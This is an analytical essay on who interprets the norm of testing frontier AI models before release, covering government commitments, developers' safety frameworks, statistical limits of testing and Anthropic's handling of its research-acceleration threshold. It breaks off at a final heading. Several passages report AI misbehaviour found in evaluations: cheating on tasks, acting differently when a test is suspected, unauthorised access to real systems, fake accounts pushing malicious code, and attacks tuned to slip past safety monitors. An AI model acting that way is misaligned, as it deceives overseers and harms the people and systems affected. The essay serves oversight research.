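# Who Decides What Counts as Adequate Testing of Frontier AI Models

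## What is the testing norm, and what does it mean to have authority over its meaning?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers normally test such a model before releasing it, partly to learn whether it could help someone run a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Since 2023, leading developers and many governments have said publicly that this testing should happen. The testing norm is this shared expectation that someone should test a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards around them, before release. There is far less agreement about how much testing is enough and whose answer counts. Companies, standards bodies, auditors, government institutes, regulators and courts all offer answers, and in that sense each interprets the norm.

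### What testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluations range from simple sets of exam questions with known answers to complex simulations, such as a company network that the model has to break into. Red-teaming is adversarial evaluation in which people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour.

Testers look at capabilities and safeguards separately. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for a malicious user without safeguards. In a safeguard test, testers try to get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, slip requests past the filters on its inputs and outputs, or get around limits on who may have an account. A model that can provide extensive information about pathogens may still be fit for release if its safeguards withstand a serious attack. Weak safeguards matter much less when a model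 has no dangerous capabilities.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task on a one-line prompt may succeed with search tools, clearer instructions, fifty attempts or some further training. A failure therefore shows only that these testers did not draw out the capability with the effort they made. Test conditions affect safety scores too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how measured safety changes when a model runs inside a scaffold (software that lets it use tools and work in several steps) and when open-ended questions replace multiple-choice ones. Vulnerability differed by an order of magnitude between models, and the paper treats scores from a single question format as uninterpretable.

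Test scores alone don't determine what a developer should do. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for several components in developers' safety policies, including such thresholds and commitments to halt deployment if a concerning capability emerges before the protections against it are ready.

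### How companies and governments have stated the norm

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states the duty to test in a few words: the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, and intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The drafters conceded that evaluation was still "an open area of scientific inquiry". PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press story, pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

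That November the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. Ten countries, the EU and the main developers then held a session on testing alone. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their view that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Developers would devise and conduct tests, and governments would have a growing role in seeing that external evaluations took place. Governments gained no new legal powers, because they accepted this role "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks". A UK government press release therefore overstated the legal change when it presented the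 outcome as a move away from responsibility for determining safety "sitting solely with the companies".

The most demanding wording is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to in May 2024. Others had joined by February 2025. In the full text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each company commits to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below them. The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that governments at the same summit hoped to develop their own proposals on severe risks before the next summit in France.

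Support for the norm has since grown faster than its details have been worked out. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris declaration that promises outside testing "where appropriate". The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories also agreed that no "actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization", can manage all these risks alone (Dutch government, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*).

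### Five points left open

A developer that wanted to follow the 2023 and 2024 commitments exactly would still have to decide at least five matters for itself.

| Open point | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test for | Biological, chemical and radiological; cyber; tool use; self-replication; bias and other societal risks | National security, public safety, significant societal harm | "Severe risks", which each company specifies |
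| When to test | For major public releases | Before and after deployment | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" |
| How hard to elicit | No standard | No standard | No standard |
| Who tests | Company staff and outsiders, including independent experts | Developers, plus external evaluations that governments help bring about | Companies, which consider outside results "as appropriate" |
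| What result stops a release | None | None | Risk above the company's own threshold that it cannot reduce |

The lists of risks differ enough to affect whether a developer complies. A developer that never tested for bias could plausibly meet the testing duty agreed at Seoul but would fall short of the White House list. The commitments also cover different models. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, while the Seoul definition includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced. A company whose new model only matched the most advanced would therefore be covered by the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

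"Before deployment" is an unclear deadline because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it to the public. The White House duty applies to public releases. The three texts also don't specify how long before release the testing must finish, or whether a developer that alters the model after testing has to start again.

Elicitation is the widest gap. The White House commitments come closest to covering it because they include a request for attention to tool use, but they don't set a level of effort. One developer could stop after an afternoon of prompting while another spent weeks training the model to behave as harmfully as it can, and both could truthfully report that they had red-teamed it.

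All three texts mention a role for outsiders in testing. In the Seoul version that role is close to optional, because companies need only explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks.

The stopping point raises a question about the burden of proof as well as the level of risk. A developer might release a model unless a test reveals danger, or only once it has shown that the model is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing focus on the second, more demanding approach, often through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. The Seoul commitments lean towards putting the burden on the developer, since a company may proceed "only if" it assesses that the remaining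 risk stays below its threshold, though this leaves the assessment to the company itself.

Some of this vagueness reflects the state of the science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, still describes methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as "nascent". Even with better measurement, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

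### How a norm takes hold

Human rights law has had vague norms and weak enforcement for much longer. In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999), Harold Koh, an American scholar of international law, responds to sceptics who complain that nobody really enforces it. He argues that enforcement happens through a process with three phases. First, institutions such as governments, courts and campaigning groups confront one another over a norm (interaction). They then argue about what the norm requires in the case at hand (interpretation). Finally, domestic legal systems absorb the norm as interpreted, until following it becomes routine (internalisation).

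Koh distinguishes four ways in which conduct can match a rule: coincidence, conformity, compliance and obedience. Coincidence is a match by chance. People who conform know the rule and follow it when convenient. People who comply accept the rule for outside reasons, such as avoiding a fine. A driver who brakes from 100 miles an hour to 60 at the sight of a police car is complying. People who obey have made the rule part of their own values, so they keep to the speed limit even on an empty road. Koh thinks law works best when most people obey in this sense.

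The testing norm has reached the interaction phase through summits and voluntary commitments, but it is stuck at interpretation. This matters because an organisation always internalises a particular reading of a norm. Suppose a developer runs the same modest set of biology questions before every release, out of habit and with no one watching. It obeys the norm as it reads it, but does not even comply if the norm is read as requiring serious elicitation and outside testers. Koh's scale presupposes a rule whose content is known, such as a speed limit.

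Koh admits that the process works only sporadically, and critics doubt the mechanism. One critic, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that he never explains how officials come to comply out of habit when a cost-benefit calculation favours violation. According to Koh, rational-choice theorists hold instead that states follow rules for as long as it serves their interests. The same disagreement applies to AI developers, who compete for customers and investors. If developers internalise norms, a respected interpreter can change what they do by persuasion, but if they follow norms out of self-interest, the interpreter needs some way to put them at a disadvantage when they depart from one.

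### Law, expertise and access

Interpretive authority is the standing to give the norm a meaning that others must follow or, in practice, do follow. It has at least three bases, and a single body seldom holds all of them.

Law is the most familiar source of authority over what a testing norm means. A legislature can write a testing duty into a statute, an agency can define its terms, and a court can decide whether a company met them. The company has to accept the result even if it thinks the agency or the judge misunderstood the technology.

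Experts gain authority over the norm's meaning by persuasion. A laboratory or institute gives the norm a meaning when other testers copy its methods without being obliged to. The Seoul signatories strengthened this kind of authority when they agreed to take account of "emerging best practice, international standards, and science", which gives influence to whoever writes the practice and the standards.

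Authority also comes from controlling access. Outside testers cannot properly test an unreleased model unless its holder gives them access, and the terms (which version, for how long, with which safeguards switched off) determine what they can find. Developers control access by default. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers agreed around the Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before deployment. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) the access they had promised. Although the institute had a public mandate and a growing technical staff, it could not assess before release whether those models had been adequately tested. Good security practice reinforces developers' control. The White House commitments, for example, call for companies to limit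 access to unreleased model weights (a model's learned parameters) to staff whose jobs require it.

### How binding is a reading?

Two bodies may both have authority and still constrain a developer to very different degrees. The standard tool for comparing them comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the "hardness" of a rule into three dimensions that can vary independently. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far the parties have given others the power to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

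The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, for example, scores high on obligation because it legally bound its parties, but low on precision because most of its commitments were very general. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed binding rules, still with little delegation. By contrast, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise, but its signatories explicitly denied it legal force.

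A precise rule can be lenient. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40; a precise limit of 55 would constrain them less. A testing rule that named one easy benchmark would likewise be precise but lenient. *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision can also conflict with delegation. The likely reason is that a detailed rule leaves a third party less to decide. A vague rule can bind tightly if it has a strong interpreter. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means.

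These dimensions describe the rule and leave out its effects. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude compliance from their definition so that one can ask whether harder rules produce more of it. A voluntary standard that every developer follows would therefore still score low on obligation, even though it has considerable interpretive authority in practice.

By this measure the Seoul commitments are soft. They are voluntary, and they delegate almost nothing, since home governments may advise on thresholds but have no power to set them. Any further precision has to come from the documents that companies write afterwards. This fits Abbott and colleagues' observation that where courts and agencies are weak, imprecise norms are mostly interpreted "by the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern". For example, under a version of Anthropic's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers'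 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make "the ultimate determination" on whether testing has sufficiently established that the model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If they decide to go ahead, they share the decision with the board.

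## Why can measurement alone not settle what is enough?

When a company's leaders decide that they have tested a model enough, only part of their decision rests on facts. Better tests can help establish whether the model can talk a novice through a step in growing a pathogen, and how often its safeguards let such requests through. But the decision also depends on judgements about acceptable risk that no test can settle. Somebody has to decide how many failures the public should put up with in return for a useful product, how skilled an attacker the safeguards should stop, and how sure the company should be before it goes ahead.

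Test results alone can't answer even the factual question of how much risk a model poses. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British institute's first year of testing, its staff wrote that they could not turn test results into risk assessments without detailed risk modelling, or working out the steps by which a capability could lead to harm. They hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model over a capability threshold. That would stop anyone from changing the criteria after seeing the results, but someone would still have to choose them.

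Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), show the difficulty. Expert teams worked on a research problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have counted as reaching it.

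More data doesn't always help. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, yet its staff wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version had "multiple plausible interpretations".

### What 3,000 clean trials show

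Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and its safeguards stop every one. If each request gets past the safeguards with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 95%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the bound is about 3/n.

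For 3,000 clean trials the bound is therefore one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot tell how much lower:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% |

If people sent the model a million dangerous requests a year, it would let through about 1,000 at the first of these rates and one at the last. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, they would need 4.6 million. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 95% to 99%.

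Some serious failures are so rare that even a large sample of tests can miss them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 94% chance of missing all three.

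Volume is becoming less of an obstacle, since Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The assumptions behind the 3/n bound are harder to satisfy, because the bound holds only for conditions like those the testers sampled. The three incidents, and a fourth that Anthropic found in August, all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Three million clean trials of other tests would not have revealed that misconfiguration.

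Deliberate misuse breaks the assumptions more thoroughly, because people who want a dangerous answer don't send requests at random. They look for a weak spot, and once they find one they can reuse it and share it. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, notes that every system the institute had tested remained open to some form of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a general-purpose bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The effort needed to find the first failure is more informative here than a failure rate per request. Testers can measure that effort, but whether several hours is enough depends on who might attack and what they could do with the answers.

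### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, since a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out an ability the model has. The difference between the score and the most the model can do is called the elicitation gap, and nobody knows how large it is for a given model. UK AISI conceded in its early account that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit anything close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

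*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), a case study from November, measures how much a test result can depend on the effort put into the attacks. UK AISI researchers gave an AI agent a harmful side task and counted how often a second model, the monitor, failed to flag it. With off-the-shelf prompting, the monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of the successful harmful actions. A tester who stopped there would have reported a nearly perfect safeguard. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the monitor missed up to 23% after the researchers put more work into the attacks. The miss rate rose at least 46-fold, although only the preparation of the attacks had changed. The study covered one agent, one retired monitor and 30 tasks, so the size of the increase may not carry over to other systems.

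Scores can also be too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its environment. A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model genuinely solved the tasks counted as successes.

In its early account, UK AISI described three levels of elicitation effort. Automated tests took a few days, a standard round with some manual work took one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming took several weeks. Staff moved up a level when the quicker tests produced something worrying, but they didn't know how often those tests would miss a real danger. They also aimed to try harder where they feared well-resourced attackers. This is sensible, but it makes the right amount of elicitation depend on which attackers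 the testing norm is supposed to guard against, which test results can't determine.

### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which has become harder to defend. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published results from its pre-deployment tests of frontier models, which had tracked the properties that let people oversee an AI agent. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concluded that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

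The figure comes from a single pre-launch test and counts the episodes in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news story on the findings. It shows that testers can no longer assume such a model is unaware of the test. It doesn't show that the model concluded each time that it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. A model that raises the possibility in almost every test might also raise it in ordinary work, in which case its suspicion would do little to distinguish tests from real use. Testers would have to compare how often it does so in each setting to find out.

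There is also some evidence that the suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic had a judge model look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2. The judge found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company did not report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment suggests that it improves behaviour. When peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told Fable 5.2 that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Telling its predecessor the same thing lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. However, peralice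 did the work in a couple of days, using one deliberately tempting task, and calls it very tentative.

If models behave better when they think someone is watching, a test that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence than one that does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed research sabotage in four models. Readers who suspect that the models recognised the test will find this much less reassuring than readers who trust it. Misbehaviour is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 took actions against real people during a cybersecurity test, often reasoning on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the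 setting is not real.

The same incident led to a dispute between Anthropic and UK AISI over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Better access might help settle such disputes. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, argues that outside evaluators need to inspect a model's internal workings, because some awareness of being tested never appears in its written reasoning. For now, experts can look at the same good behaviour and disagree about whether it would continue outside the test.

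### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In the second half of the title, they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

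One reason is that estimates become imprecise when a model can complete nearly all the available test tasks. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra discussed an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a human about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the task set and few of the tasks were very long. Cotra took the general trend more seriously than the specific number (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If a policy had required stronger safeguards at 24 hours, this result could not have established whether they were due.

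The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR updated its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR (2026) acknowledged that the new set measured a slightly different quantity. Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 50% success rate is a convention too, and an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in twenty.

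Measurement and judgement are hard to separate on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results, and that they considered none of the designs useful. The score in such a test is an expert's opinion, and though it may be a very good one, a different panel could reach another.

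### What science can still rule out

A fair objection to this argument is that it would also apply to bridges and aircraft, which engineers certify without settling every question about acceptable risk. People can disagree about how safe a model should be and still agree that some tests could not show that it is safe enough. For example, a developer that claims a failure rate below one in a million after 3,000 trials without a failure has made a mathematical mistake, however much risk it is willing to accept.

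Cybersecurity is a more realistic example. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is not enough to judge how much the model would help an attacker in another. The institute also warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. Suppose a developer announces that its model poses no cyber risk because it scored low on a single automated question set covering one area. Regulators, auditors and rival companies could all reject that as inadequate testing without first agreeing on how much cyber risk is acceptable.

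## What do developers' own frameworks count as enough, and what holds developers to them?

Most leading developers have written down in advance how they will make the judgements that test results leave open. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published documents on how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does about the results. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

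Three of these documents cover the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. When the company published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The three differ on the five points that the early commitments left open, and on who decides:

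| Open point | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test for | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| When to test | For a risk report every three to six months, and when a significantly more capable model goes public | Before a frontier model's external release | Throughout the model's life |
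| How hard to elicit | "Significant effort", with no set amount | Enough to approximate what the expected attacker could draw out | No set amount |
| Who tests | Staff, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Staff, with outsiders where OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | Staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| What result stops a release | None fixed; executives weigh risks against benefits | High capability without sufficient safeguards | A critical capability level without sufficient safeguards |
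| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

These documents specify which risks matter and who signs off in much more detail than the Seoul commitments do. They are still vague about elicitation, and Anthropic's has become vaguer. Until October 2024, its policy called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic replaced both numbers with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

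The numbers did make lapses easier to identify. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it acknowledged that in one area its staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Staff could recognise the missing buffer as a lapse because the policy specified one, whereas a promise of "significant effort" is much harder to check.

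Meta and xAI set different standards in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta reserved its strictest measures for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere. xAI would deploy a model that answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. That rule is precise but lenient. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean trials, about 60 refusals in a row would establish that rate with 95% confidence.

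### Who signs off

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say on its risk assessments. The current policy makes the officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also proposes amendments, approves development and release decisions, and receives reports that staff have broken the policy.

There are some checks on this. Staff can report a breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. The board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve it.

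At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. The board can reverse the decision. Google added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls the section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. At all three companies, the people who decide whether testing was sufficient are employees or board members of the company that wants to release the model.

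### Cyber capability in two frameworks

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each have a new model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

OpenAI would first ask whether the model has reached its "High" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help. Someone has to decide which bottlenecks matter and what counts as "reasonably well-defended". Staff then run automated tests, and a high enough score suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can accept that evidence or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming.

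OpenAI can still sell a model that crosses the threshold, but only if its leadership is satisfied that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it had strengthened the meaning of that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the wording of that trigger.

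Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills, but its policy sets no cyber threshold that the model could cross. The policy covers "catastrophic" risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A model that could shut down a few hospitals might well fall outside the policy. The policy's list of threats is a minimum, so the company could add cyber to a risk report. Otherwise, the model's hacking ability would matter mainly where it contributed to another threat, for instance by making a misaligned model better at sabotage.

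In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz acknowledges the argument for leaving cyber out, that it is not catastrophic enough on its own, but finds the omission odd "even now". He has a good point, because even a threshold as loose as OpenAI's obliges someone to record a decision about whether the model has crossed it, and outsiders can then dispute that decision.

### Changing the promise

Developers can also change what their frameworks promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version, the company would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

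Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed that unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Its reason was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

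Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic's own staff had given that impression. He said that in almost every conversation he'd had with employees about the policy, they had described it as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

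Karnofsky is right about the text, but the critic's objection is that people outside Anthropic relied on the promise. They valued it because they expected the company to keep it even when doing so became difficult. If Anthropic can amend the promise once it expects that difficulty, the promise protects them much less than they thought.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor with a comparable model lacks strong safety measures, which is the case the collective action argument is about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

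Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do restrain OpenAI, particularly the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

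The same update dropped a rule against releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split, with several praising the clearer risk categories and others voicing concern. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so replacing it with a test of whether safeguards are sufficient was a smaller change than it first appears, though it removed a fixed level of risk above which a model could not be released.

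### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had to apply one of its own thresholds in a close case. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

In the policy's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). For the doubling to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely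 to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic rewrote this definition on 8 July 2026. Its staff had been discussing whether it would count if AI tools sped up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress level. Anthropic decided that it would not, because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is defensible and the company published it, but its next report assessed its models as of 15 July, one week after the change.

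Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Outside reviewers saw a less certain version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

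On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. With the numbers in the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year, against 81-fold at the threshold, so "less than two" was true but not very informative. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

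In a wider assessment published the same day, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as before October 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared that finding with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and she had not seen the unredacted report.

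Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had stated in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

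### What followed from crossing it

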